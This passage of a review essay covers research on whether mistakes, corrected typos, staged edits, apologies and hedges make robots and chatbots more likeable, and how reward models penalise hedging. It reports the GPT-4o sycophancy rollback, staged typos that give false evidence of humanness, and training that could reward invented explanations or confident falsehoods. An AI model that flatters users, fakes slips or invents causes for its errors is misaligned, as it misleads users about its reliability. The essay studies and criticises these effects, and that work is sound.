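|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, correct | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Strict, correct | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Polite, with errors | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Strict, with errors | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

With the robot arm, students rated the strict version that worked much higher than the polite version that made errors on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues say in their summary that the same was true of the wheeled robot, but their figures don't support this. For the wheeled robot, none of the three differences between those versions was significant, and the median enjoyment rating was half a point higher for the polite version that made errors. With both robots, students preferred a polite version that worked to a polite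 one that made errors.

The polite arm's errors may also have been worse than the strict arm's. If a student asked the polite arm for a black cube, it might bring a red one, overriding their choice. The strict arm never offered a choice, so its error was only to bring the cubes in an awkward order. This could explain why the polite, faulty arm had the lowest median trust, although the gap between the two faulty arms was not significant.

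Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that politeness raised expectations and made the errors more disappointing. Other research gives this some support. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people trusted an error-prone robot less if it had first made friendly conversation with them. Cha and colleagues found that people thought a chatty robot was more capable than a terse one until it made an error, after which they thought it was less capable than the terse one.

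At the end, Kumar and colleagues asked the students which version was best for the task. About 60% in each group picked the polite robot that worked. The version most often named as worst was the polite, faulty one for the arm (57%) and the strict, faulty one for the wheeled robot (41%).

These choices are closer to preference data for chatbots than anything in the Salzburg experiment, where nobody saw both robots. Kumar's students could compare the robots, much as raters compare a chatbot's answers. Someone who has just used a working robot knows how much worse the errors make a faulty one, while a person who meets only the faulty one can find it funny without knowing what they are missing.

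### Low stakes and novelty

People may have liked some faulty robots and not others because some errors mattered less to them. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that the errors in the positive studies weren't critical and had little personal relevance to the participants. In the Salzburg study, for example, nobody needed the LEGO bridge. They also mention an experiment in which errors with severe consequences reduced trust in a robot more than errors with mild ones. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues list the severity of an error's consequences among the questions that still need work.

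Low stakes probably help, but they are not enough. Nothing important depended on Jorge's virtual boxes or Kumar's coloured cubes, and people still reacted badly. Kumar and colleagues argue that people forgive errors they can easily fix. But they also say that the cubes were easy to put right, while the students could do nothing about the wheeled robot's mistakes. Even so, it was the cube errors that the students reacted badly to.

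A better predictor may be whether the error hinders what the person is trying to do. Kumar's students had a pattern to complete, and Jorge's players had boxes to move. Ragni's players were trying to win, and their opponent's errors didn't stop them. The participants with NAO had no goal beyond doing what it asked, and some of its requests, such as building "something creative", had no wrong answer.

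This explanation came after the results and fits most of them, but it doesn't fit the kitchen experiment well. The robot's wrong gestures there hampered people, who still liked it more than the motionless one. A proper test would use one robot and one error, and vary only whether the error obstructed the participant.

Novelty could explain some of the goodwill too. Mirnig and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants had never interacted with a robot and may have been patient because the technology captivated them. Kumar's students had worked with robots in class and were much less forgiving, at least of the arm. But the two experiments also differed in the robots, the tasks and the kinds of error, so comparing them can't show whether novelty made the difference.

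Other studies offer little evidence on whether a robot's mistakes become less appealing as the novelty wears off. Of the 52 studies in Honig and Oron-Gilad's review, 16 used people with little experience of robots, two used experienced people, and 30 didn't say. To measure how quickly the appeal fades, researchers would have to follow the same people over weeks. Gompei and Umemuro's experiment followed people for only two days, and they responded better to the error on the second day, the opposite of what we would expect if the appeal came from novelty.

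Both explanations make the positive results less relevant to chatbots. A chatbot's wrong answer usually gets in the user's way, and regular users no longer find it novel that a chatbot can talk. None of these robots expressed doubt about an answer, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about hedging.

The table below compares the main experiments. A dash means that there is no result to give.

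| Study | Kind of error | Stakes | Liking or enjoyment | Trust | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirnig and colleagues | Awkward silences, interruptions, speech loops, failed grasp | Very low | Liking rose | – | – |
| Salem and colleagues (2013) | Gestures that contradicted speech | Low | Liking rose, compared with a motionless robot | – | Worse |
| Ragni and colleagues | Wrong answers from an opponent | Low | Enjoyment rose | Robot seemed less reliable | Worse |
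| Gompei and Umemuro | Slips of the tongue | Low | Familiarity rose after a later slip | Early slips may reduce sincerity | – |
| Short and colleagues | Cheating or false announcements | Low | Engagement rose | – | – |
| Salem and colleagues (2015) | Erratic behaviour at home | Mixed | – | Ratings fell, compliance did not | No change |
| Lee and colleagues | Service mistake, in a survey | Imagined | Opinion of robot fell | – | – |
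| Brooks, Begum and Yanco | Various failures, in a survey | Varied, imagined | Ratings fell | Fell | – |
| Jorge and colleagues | Broken and misplaced boxes | Low | Liking fell | Fell | – |
| Kumar and colleagues, arm | Wrong cube or awkward order | Low | Enjoyment fell | Fell | Everyone finished |
| Kumar and colleagues, wheeled robot | Wrong room or wrong order | Low | Enjoyment fell only for the polite version | Fell only for the polite version | Everyone finished |

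## Experiments with chatbots that slip, correct themselves or apologise

### A typo and an asterisk

The smallest mistake a website chatbot can make in its text is a typo. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) reports seven experiments and a pilot survey, with 3,399 participants in total, on how people react when a customer service agent makes a typo and then corrects it.

Most people expect typos to do harm. In the pilot, 403 people imagined either contacting a company's support staff or managing them, and rated from 1 to 7 how keen customers would be to deal with an agent. The average was 5.76 for an agent who made no typos and 3.80 for one who made several and corrected them. Only 18% could think of a situation in which typos might be good.

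In the first experiment, 385 people chatted live with "Angela", a simple scripted chatbot that interviewed them about their wellbeing. The researchers didn't say whether Angela was a person or a program. For half of the participants, Angela typed "helo" followed by "*help", and later "talking" followed by "*taking". People often use an asterisk this way to correct typos in text messages. Participants answered four questions about how human Angela seemed, including whether it would get a joke and whether it ever got tired. The average rating was 3.99 out of 7 with the corrected typos and 3.27 without them. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed (4.91 and 4.70), and the gap could easily be due to chance.

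Bluvstein and colleagues suspect that helpfulness didn't rise because Angela only asked questions and had no problem to solve. In another experiment, 301 people imagined having trouble with their phone company and saw a screenshot of an agent's greeting. When the agent typed "esle" and corrected it to "else", perceived humanness rose from 2.73 to 5.15 and expected helpfulness from 4.02 to 5.12. People were also more interested in dealing with that agent again.

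The effect on humanness was more than three times as large in the screenshot as in the live chat, probably because a short greeting gives people little else to judge by, while several minutes of chatting with a crude script gives them many other clues. One slip in a long conversation would probably matter even less. The helpfulness ratings from the screenshot are only guesses, since the agent had not yet helped anyone.

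People seem to find it hard to judge humanness from text. When research assistants did the typing, participants rated their humanness 3.58 on average without typos, not much higher than the scripted chatbot's, and 4.31 with corrected typos. In another experiment with 815 people, a corrected typo made an agent seem more human than a name or a photograph of a person did.

### When people know it is a chatbot

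Companies often disclose that an agent is a chatbot, and some American states require them to. To test whether the effect persists when people know they are talking to a chatbot, Bluvstein and colleagues had 386 people watch a greeting appear line by line. They told some that the agent was an AI-powered chatbot, told others that it was a new employee, and did not tell the rest what it was. The table shows the average ratings of humanness.

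| What people knew | No typo | Corrected typo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.83 |
| It was a human employee | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.52 |
| It was a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.72 |

The typo still made a chatbot seem more human when users knew it was a chatbot, but the gain was less than half as large. Bluvstein and colleagues conclude that companies can be honest about their chatbots and still benefit from making them seem more human.

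I would put it less strongly, because the paper's own figures show little sign that the typo made people feel friendlier towards a chatbot they knew was a chatbot. Its warmth rating was 4.60 without the typo and 4.68 with it. Warmth did rise by half a point or more when people thought the agent was human or didn't know. Across all three groups, the typo made the agent seem much more careless, with ratings rising from 2.21 to 3.84, but not less competent.

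Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that hitting a neighbouring key may seem especially human because it implies a body. A chatbot has no fingers, and every typo in these experiments was scripted. A company that discloses its chatbot but scripts keyboard slips is honest about what customers are talking to, but gives them false evidence of how it works.

### Whether the correction does the work

In *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018) had people ask prepared questions of a "chatbot" that a researcher operated. Typos in the replies made the agent seem less human, less intelligent and less socially attractive. Social attractiveness is close to liking, so this is one of the few direct results on whether people like a chatbot that makes typos.

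Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021) got a similar result in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, in which 228 people made a pretend booking for an electric bike. Half used a plain chatbot. The others used "Laura", which introduced itself by name, used emoticons, paused as if typing and said it wasn't human. Some versions of each chatbot made typos throughout the booking, such as "Heloo" and "hannovr" for Hanover, and never corrected them.

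The typos lowered Laura's score for humanness from 6.50 to 5.76, and its score for social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone, from 3.76 to 3.13. Perceived service quality fell from 5.41 to 5.02, but not significantly. None of the plain chatbot's three scores changed significantly. In their comments, participants tended to blame the developer, and one called typing errors "a sign of unprofessionalism".

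Bluvstein and colleagues propose that results differ depending on whether the error is corrected. Studies that found harm mostly showed people uncorrected errors, often in finished texts such as emails and essays. They argue that a correction shows that the writer is paying attention and cares what others think, and that people don't expect either from a machine.

An experiment with 518 people tested this in another live chat, using the "helo" and "talking" typos. Humanness ratings averaged 3.45 with no typos, 3.50 with uncorrected typos and 4.07 with corrected ones, so almost all of the gain came from the correction. A second experiment, with 391 people and different typos, showed the same pattern.

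Some people may have overlooked the uncorrected typos, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers asked which typo the agent had made, 66 of the 173 people who had seen uncorrected typos got it wrong, compared with 23 of the 156 who had seen corrected ones. Leaving out the people who got it wrong didn't change the results.

It's harder to rule out that the asterisk, rather than the correction, made the agent seem human. People who text a lot often type corrections like "*help", so the format might make an agent seem human even if users didn't care about the correction itself. A chatbot that wrote "Correction: the previous message should read 'help'" would be just as attentive, but I doubt it would seem as human. Comparing the two would separate the effect of correcting a mistake from the effect of the correction's style.

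The proposal accounts for the gains from corrected typos, but it also leaves unexplained why uncorrected typos did no harm in Bluvstein's chat and clear harm in Bührke's. Laura made more typos, admitted to being a chatbot and was handling a booking, where a misspelt city might make a customer doubt that the order will go through. Any of these differences could explain the harm. Neither team gave an openly artificial agent the same typos with and without corrections, which would be needed to find out.

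Where correction clearly helped, it made the chatbot seem more human but not more likeable. In the chat with 518 people, satisfaction hardly differed between the three versions, and nor did a closeness score that included a question about how much people liked the agent. Closeness did rise significantly in the experiment where research assistants typed the messages, so the best evidence that a corrected typo makes an agent more likeable comes from the one experiment that used people instead of a chatbot.

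### Hesitation and edits at random

Some designers have gone further and made a language model imitate a person typing. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built three chat partners on GPT-3.5 that differed in how their text appeared. (This is a different Zhou from the one whose team devised the Marvin trivia game.) "Blue" answered normally, "Green" typed slowly with pauses, and "Red" paused and edited its text as it typed. Participants chatted with each partner about their hobbies for up to five messages, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI.

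Zhou and Hu recruited 20 people but could analyse only 11, mostly because the others hadn't finished. Six of the 11 enjoyed talking to Red most, three preferred Blue and two preferred Green. Red also scored slightly higher than Blue for naturalness, human-likeness, competence and friendliness, but none of the differences was significant. If 11 people chose among three partners at random, one partner would get six or more votes about 37% of the time.

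Green scored lowest for human-likeness, averaging 1.7 out of 5, against 2.5 for Blue and 2.9 for Red. Participants found it sluggish, "dumb" and "robotic". A pause alone just looks slow, while a visible edit suggests that the writer used the time to think. But many of the complaints were that Green repeated people's words back to them and lost track of the conversation, which had nothing to do with its pauses. The model wrote fresh replies for every chat, so Green's low score may be partly due to chance.

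The software made random edits to a finished reply, putting in a synonym or a superfluous word, and then restored the model's original text. Zhou and Hu describe this as a way to convey uncertainty, but Red was no more likely to edit words where the model was uncertain. The mistakes were therefore staged, and so was any doubt they suggested. Some participants nevertheless took the edits as signs of intelligence and felt that Red was thinking about its answers.

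Not everyone liked the corrections. One person who noticed Red correcting typos and rewriting earlier answers found the imitation of human behaviour "creepy", and another thought the software should hide the edits.

### Forgiving an error without liking it

Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, propose that people see a minor error as normal when a humanlike chatbot makes it, because everyone makes mistakes. This would make them less inclined to look for the error's cause and keep them more satisfied with the service. Two experiments generally supported this account.

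It also fits part of the bike experiment, which Brendel helped to run. Laura with typos still scored well above the plain chatbot without them for service quality (5.02 against 4.25), so a humanlike manner mattered far more than correct spelling. But participants did look for a cause of the typos, and they attributed them to the developer. Perhaps a misspelt greeting doesn't seem normal when it comes from a chatbot that has just said it isn't human.

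Brendel and colleagues recommend humanlike design especially for chatbots that run on language models, because these are more likely to make errors. I find this worrying, because users learn when not to rely on a chatbot by looking for the causes of its errors. If a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund deadline and the customer dismisses the mistake, they won't ask whether its other dates are guesses too. If staged slips make a chatbot seem more human, they might also make its real errors seem more forgivable, although no one has tested the two effects together.

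This is roughly the reverse of one explanation for the pratfall effect, that a mishap makes people pay closer attention.

In *Off the Mark*, Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022) examined which errors people forgive. They compared technical errors, where the AI fails to do a task, with social errors, where it does the task but breaks a social norm. In two online experiments, 268 and 339 Americans imagined asking a voice assistant to tell a joke in front of family and friends. The table shows how likeable they found the assistant.

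| What the assistant did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Told an inoffensive joke | 5.84 | 5.32 |
| Told a joke about blondes | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Needed the command three times, then gave up | 4.15 | 4.78 |
| Failed to respond | 3.81 | 4.38 |
| Told a joke against people of colour | 3.69 | 3.46 |

Mueller and colleagues say these results support "the notion of the pratfall effect", because people liked the assistant about as much after the mildly offensive joke as after the inoffensive one. But a pratfall is supposed to make someone more likeable, and in both experiments people liked the error-free assistant slightly more. They forgave the minor social error, but it did not make them like the assistant more.

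Their explanation for the missing gain is that a celebrity or an expert can seem unapproachable until they slip up, but people may never have felt that way about a faceless AI, so a blunder wouldn't make it seem more approachable. If that's right, chatbots are poor candidates for the pratfall effect Aronson described.

The comparison also favours social errors because an assistant that makes one still does what it was asked. It tells a joke, even if the joke is about blondes, while an assistant that gives up leaves its owner without a joke in front of the family. The results may therefore depend less on whether an error is social or technical than on whether the person got what they asked for, which also seemed to matter in the robot experiments.

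Errors again affected trust differently from liking when 301 people imagined asking an assistant for music. Their confidence in its abilities averaged 5.16 if it played an ordinary pop song, 4.50 if the song had explicit lyrics and 3.43 if the assistant didn't respond. Even a minor social error significantly lowered this kind of trust, though it hardly affected likability in the joke experiments.

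### Which apology people choose

In a preregistered experiment, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (*Who's Sorry Now*, 2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies for a chatbot's mistakes. Participants read three conversations between a chatbot and a user named Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked solving problems. In another, it cited a journal article that didn't exist, and in the third it gave her the wrong time for a booking.

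Each time Alice pointed out the problem, participants chose between two apologies. A rote apology just said "I'm sorry" and gave a better answer. An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a mix-up over time zones, while an empathic one acknowledged how the error might have affected her. All three types gave the same better answer.

Across 1,326 choices, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. The table shows which apology they preferred after each error, with p-values in brackets. The corrected threshold for significance was again about 0.017.

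| Error | Explanatory or empathic | Explanatory or rote | Empathic or rote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory (below 0.001) | Explanatory (below 0.001) | Empathic (0.005) |
| Gender bias | Empathic (0.001) | No clear preference (0.333) | Empathic (below 0.001) |
| Invented article | No clear preference (0.205) | No clear preference (0.040) | No clear preference (0.434) |

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Of those who rejected one, 19% complained of unnecessary information and 12% said it made excuses or shifted the blame. The second complaint was a particular problem in the bias conversation, where the chatbot attributed its assumption about women to stereotypes in its training data. Some people found the empathic apologies grovelling, patronising or fake. Of those who chose a rote apology, 61% liked that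 it was short.

No style of apology did clearly better than the others for the invented article, the error most specific to language models. People were also less willing to trust the chatbot again after the invented article or the biased advice than after the wrong booking time. An apology may not help someone much if they now have to check every reference.

These choices closely resemble the data developers use to train chatbots, and Ashktorab and colleagues even analysed them with the Bradley-Terry formula. But the participants couldn't check whether an explanation was true. "I didn't account for the time zone" is satisfying to read whether or not time zones had anything to do with the error. Training a chatbot on such choices would therefore reward it for offering a plausible cause every time, even when it couldn't identify what went wrong.

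The experiment doesn't show that an error followed by a good apology is better than getting the answer right the first time, because no chatbot in it answered Alice correctly at first. Every conversation also ended with the error corrected and Alice grateful, so conditions were unusually favourable to the apologies.

Explanations can also backfire. In another experiment by Mueller and colleagues, 337 people imagined asking a voice assistant to suggest a gift for a friend. Sometimes the assistant explained that it was using their search history and customer ratings. The explanation made the assistant seem more useful if it then suggested offensive gifts, but less useful if it then failed to suggest anything. Mueller and colleagues think the explanation had raised people's expectations.

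### When a language model gets the content wrong

A misspelt greeting is very different from a wrong answer. Few experiments examine how people feel about a language model that gives wrong answers, and almost all the recent ones measure something other than liking.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked on diagrams with a generative AI. The researchers inserted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output and designed incentives that gave people a reason to decide carefully whether to use it. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. To the researchers' surprise, errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This suggests that people don't judge an AI especially harshly for getting something simple wrong, but it doesn't suggest that they like such errors.

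Outside the laboratory, people may keep using a chatbot after quite serious errors. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports interviews in which people who felt that AI had made them more capable tended to keep using it anyway. A chatbot prepared a presentation that almost embarrassed Rhonda, an American small-business owner, in front of investors. She kept using the chatbot because she felt that AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Dagmar, in Germany, used chatbots as companions and for translation in her legal practice, though she warned that their wrong results were hard to tell from right ones.

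Both women put up with the chatbot's errors for the sake of everything else it did, but neither seems to have liked the errors. A company that looked only at whether customers came back could easily mistake this tolerance for approval.

One earlier experiment came closer to measuring feelings, although it used a virtual agent on a screen rather than a language model. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted by reaction*, found that people felt less empathy for the agent after it made a mistake on a shared task. People were more accepting of its mistakes when it reacted or had a body colour they preferred, but neither affected their empathy for it.

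Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, used no human participants. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions for recovering from errors, with a personality and tone for each kind of task, and had eight AI evaluators score its replies. The average score was 48.9% without the instructions and 76.7% with them. But there were only four conversations in each set, and the evaluators of the two sets had received different guidance, so the comparison is weak even as a measure of what AI evaluators prefer.

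To create the errors, Hill and colleagues replied to each of the model's answers with "I don't think that is right. Please try again", whether or not it had made a mistake. The scoring then gave credit for identifying the error and reassuring the user, so a model could earn points by admitting to a mistake it hadn't made. Calibrated honesty would sometimes require the model to check its answer and politely stand by it.

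None of these studies compares how much people like the same language model when it gets something wrong and when it gets it right. A chatbot version of Aronson's experiment would need to make that comparison for both a strong model and a weak one.

### Flaws that please and flaws that don't

It helps to sort the flaws in these experiments by whether they affected the form of a message or its content, whether the chatbot corrected them, and how much trouble they caused the user.

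| Flaw | Form or content | Corrected | Cost to the user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos with an asterisk | Form | Yes | Almost none | More human, but no clear gain in liking for a chatbot |
| Typos left alone | Form | No | Almost none | No change, or less human and less attractive |
| Pauses | Form | – | A short wait | Least popular, in a tiny trial |
| Pauses and random edits | Form | Yes | A short wait | Most popular, but possibly by chance |
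| Joke about blondes | Content | No | Slight embarrassment, imagined | About as likeable as no error |
| Racist joke | Content | No | Serious embarrassment, imagined | Much less likeable |
| Failed command | Content | No | Task not done, imagined | Less likeable |
| Faulty diagrams | Content | No | Poorer results | Less use |
| Wrong time, biased advice, invented article | Content | Yes, with an apology | Small, imagined | Not compared with a correct answer |

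The only flaw with solid evidence in its favour is a minor error of form that the chatbot corrects immediately, and the main benefit is that the chatbot seems more human. No error of content made people like a chatbot more. At best, people liked a chatbot that made such an error as much as one that didn't, and that was after a joke that had arguably worked.

The experiments don't establish that people forgive errors of form and punish errors of content, because they don't separate the type of error from the harm it caused. The typos were all harmless, and most of the content errors left the user with a worse result. A fair test would include a harmful typo, such as a wrong digit in a bank account number, and a harmless error of fact, such as crediting a film to the wrong director in a casual chat. I suspect harm would matter more than the type of error, because people are unlikely to find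 a typo endearing if it misdirects a payment.

No experiment in the table tested a slip like the staged one about Mauritania, which is a minor error of content that the chatbot corrects without being asked. The typo experiments give some reason to think the slip would make the chatbot seem more human, but the content experiments give no reason to think people would like the chatbot more or choose the answer with the slip over the plain one. The table doesn't cover hedges because none of these experiments varied whether a chatbot said it was unsure of an answer.

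## What human choices and reward models reward

In most of the experiments so far, people spent time with one partner, such as the quiz contestant or the NAO robot, and then rated it. The people who produce training data for chatbots, however, usually read two answers to the same prompt side by side and pick one.

This design leaves much less room for a pratfall effect. Suppose a rater sees "It's Nouakchott" next to "It's Nouadhibou. No, sorry, that's the second city! It's Nouakchott." Both answers end with the right city, but the rater can see from the first that the mistake was avoidable. If the chatbot never corrects its mistake and the rater spots it, the answer loses. If the rater doesn't spot it, the answer may win, but not because the mistake made the chatbot more likable.

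For a mistake to help an answer win on charm, a rater would have to notice it, see a flawless alternative and still choose the flawed answer. Kumar's engineering students had a similar choice between robots, and most picked the polite one that worked. Some distracted students were keener to buy the broken chocolate bar, but there was no unbroken bar beside it.

### Ratings from people who use the product

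Developers also collect ratings from people who use their chatbots, and these are closer to the pratfall experiments. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on an answer has usually seen only that answer. They may also have used the chatbot for months and come to think highly of it, as the Minnesota students thought highly of the strong contestant before his spill. If funny slips are rewarded at all, it is probably in these ratings.

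In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

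OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

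The episode shows that users' liking can enter the reward and change a widely used chatbot in a single update. It is weaker evidence about how users respond to mistakes. Users seem to have rewarded agreement, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so many visible errors probably lower the reward here too. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs-up signal's contribution to the problem is unknown.

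Comparing answers side by side wouldn't necessarily have prevented the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests can include such comparisons, and users may well prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one. Seeing a second answer makes factual errors easier to notice, but people don't usually think of a compliment they receive as an error.

### How a slight preference could grow

Even a weak liking for slips could matter, because training can amplify it. In the standard theory of preference-based training, the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for drifting gives each response $y$ a probability of

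$$P_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto P_{\text{start}}(y) \times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that 55% of raters prefer an answer with a corrected slip to the same answer without one. The answer with the slip then gets a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20, the same as for the charm hedge in the earlier example. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training would raise the share of a chatbot's answers that contain such slips from 1% to about 7%. If only 45% of raters prefer the slip, the same training would lower the share from 1% to about 0.14%.

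The table shows how often a chatbot with a 1% habit would slip after training, for different preferences and penalties.

| Raters who prefer the slip | Strong penalty (β = 0.2) | Medium penalty (β = 0.1) | Weak penalty (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.37% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 55% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 36% |
| 60% | 7.1% | 37% | 97% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured what share of raters would prefer a slip. They are based on five assumptions: the preference is the same for every question, the reward model learns it exactly, answers with and without a slip are otherwise equally good, training reaches the theoretical optimum, and nothing else affects the reward.

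The last assumption is especially unrealistic. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them. If liking made up a tenth of the total reward and slips didn't affect the rest, the 1% habit would grow to only 1.2%. A reward for accuracy or brevity could easily cancel even that increase.

The starting rate matters too, because the formula multiplies how often a chatbot already does something. With a 55% preference and a medium penalty, a chatbot that slips in 0.01% of its answers would reach only about 0.07%. Corrected slips of the Nouadhibou kind are presumably rare in a chatbot's written answers, while phrases such as "I think" are common. Ordinary preference training is therefore more likely to change how often a chatbot hedges than to make it start slipping regularly. Whether it hedges more or less depends on whether raters prefer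 hedged answers.

### Early evidence on hedged facts

There is evidence that raters lean against hedges in factual answers. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty and doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often.

The raters disliked expressions of doubt, but they didn't favor expressions of certainty either. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and plain texts did better than emphatic ones. The competing texts differed in many other ways, though, and some hedged texts may have lost because their writers knew less.

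Zhou's team then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a hedged opening with the average score would beat a plain one in only about three comparisons in a thousand.

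This bias is far stronger than the one the raters showed. A reward model may therefore exaggerate a mild human preference, which would make the amplification worse than in the table above. But the openings contained no answers, and a fragment such as "I think it's" is an odd thing to score, so the size of the gap is somewhat doubtful.

The same pattern appeared in chatbots. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained on example answers both hedged more often than they expressed certainty. A later version trained on human preferences did the reverse. These models, tested in 2023, are long out of date, but they are a rare case in which outsiders could compare versions from successive stages of training.

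*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models have a similar bias in favour of high confidence scores. The researchers made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer.

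Leng and colleagues also asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Before preference training, the ratings were spread widely, and afterwards they were mostly near the top. The researchers plausibly concluded that the reward models' bias contributes to this overconfidence. A confidence score is a more artificial signal than "I think", but the two experiments had similar results.

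### Five reward models and one phrase

More recent reward models still penalise hedges heavily. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of RewardBench 2, a public ranking of such models. The oldest was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou's team had examined.

The researchers used four sets of questions with known answers, covering school mathematics, exam subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. They wrote each answer in two ways, beginning either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They checked how often each reward model scored the right answer above a wrong one.

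Hedging the right answer reduced this accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, a plain wrong answer beat a hedged right answer more often than not. A chatbot trained on these rewards could earn a higher reward by stating a falsehood flatly than by hedging the correct answer.

The reward models also did little to reward hedging a wrong answer. In 19 of the 20 combinations, a wrong answer usually scored higher without a hedge than with one. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model, scored the hedged version higher for fewer than 1% of the wrong mathematics answers.

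There was little sign that reward models penalize hedging less on questions they can't answer themselves. On the exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the plain right answer above a hedged version of it 99.7% of the time when it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

Fein and colleagues found a simple way to remove most of the penalty. Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers took hundreds of answers with and without the hedge, found the average point for each group, and drew an arrow from one average to the other. They then removed the part of each new point that lay along this arrow:

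$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here $h$ is the point for an answer, $p$ is the arrow scaled to a length of 1, and $p \cdot h$ measures how far the point extends in the arrow's direction. The reward model scores $h_{\text{new}}$ instead of $h$. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the right answer had a hedge. A negative number means the hedge helped.

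| Reward model | Loss before | Loss after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

The repair barely affected other judgments, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after. The reward models also became more selective about rewarding hedges. They still usually scored the plain version of the right answer higher when they could identify that answer, but when they couldn't, the hedged version now usually scored higher in 18 of the 20 combinations.

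The table also shows that the oldest model had by far the smallest penalty. Length may be part of the reason, since a hedge makes an answer longer. Developers have trained newer reward models not to favour long answers, and Fein's team found that some now favour short ones too much. AllenAI's model picked a concise correct solution over a wrong one 81% of the time, but only 56% when the correct solution was nearly three times as long. The old OpenAssistant model rewarded extra length.

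Length is unlikely to explain the whole penalty for hedging. The hedge added fewer than ten words, and in Zhou's experiment a hedged opening scored well below an emphatic one of about the same length. But the emphatic openings also scored below the plain ones, so reward models may penalize any preamble. Testing a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "Having looked at the question, my reply is that the answer is", would show how much of the penalty is for expressing doubt.

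Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with either version of the rewards, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is still a prediction. They also tested only reward models that anyone can download. The private ones used to train the leading chatbots may treat hedges differently.

Removing the penalty doesn't make reward models reward calibration. After the repair, they still scored a hedged right answer above a plain one in roughly a quarter to just under half of the cases they could judge correctly. A chatbot that hedged on facts it never got wrong would lose less reward than before.

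### When the chatbot really is unsure

To decide what counts as a bias, Fein and colleagues needed an ideal to compare the reward models with. They proposed that a reward model capable of the task should rank answers in this order:

1. a plain right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. a hedged wrong answer
4. a plain wrong answer

A reader who wants facts would probably agree with this ranking. But it depends on whether the answer is right, which the chatbot may not be able to determine when it writes the answer. If the chatbot that names Nouakchott six times out of ten is also right 60% of the time on similar questions, "I think" is an honest hedge. The ranking still gives that hedge a lower reward than a confident answer whenever the answer is right.

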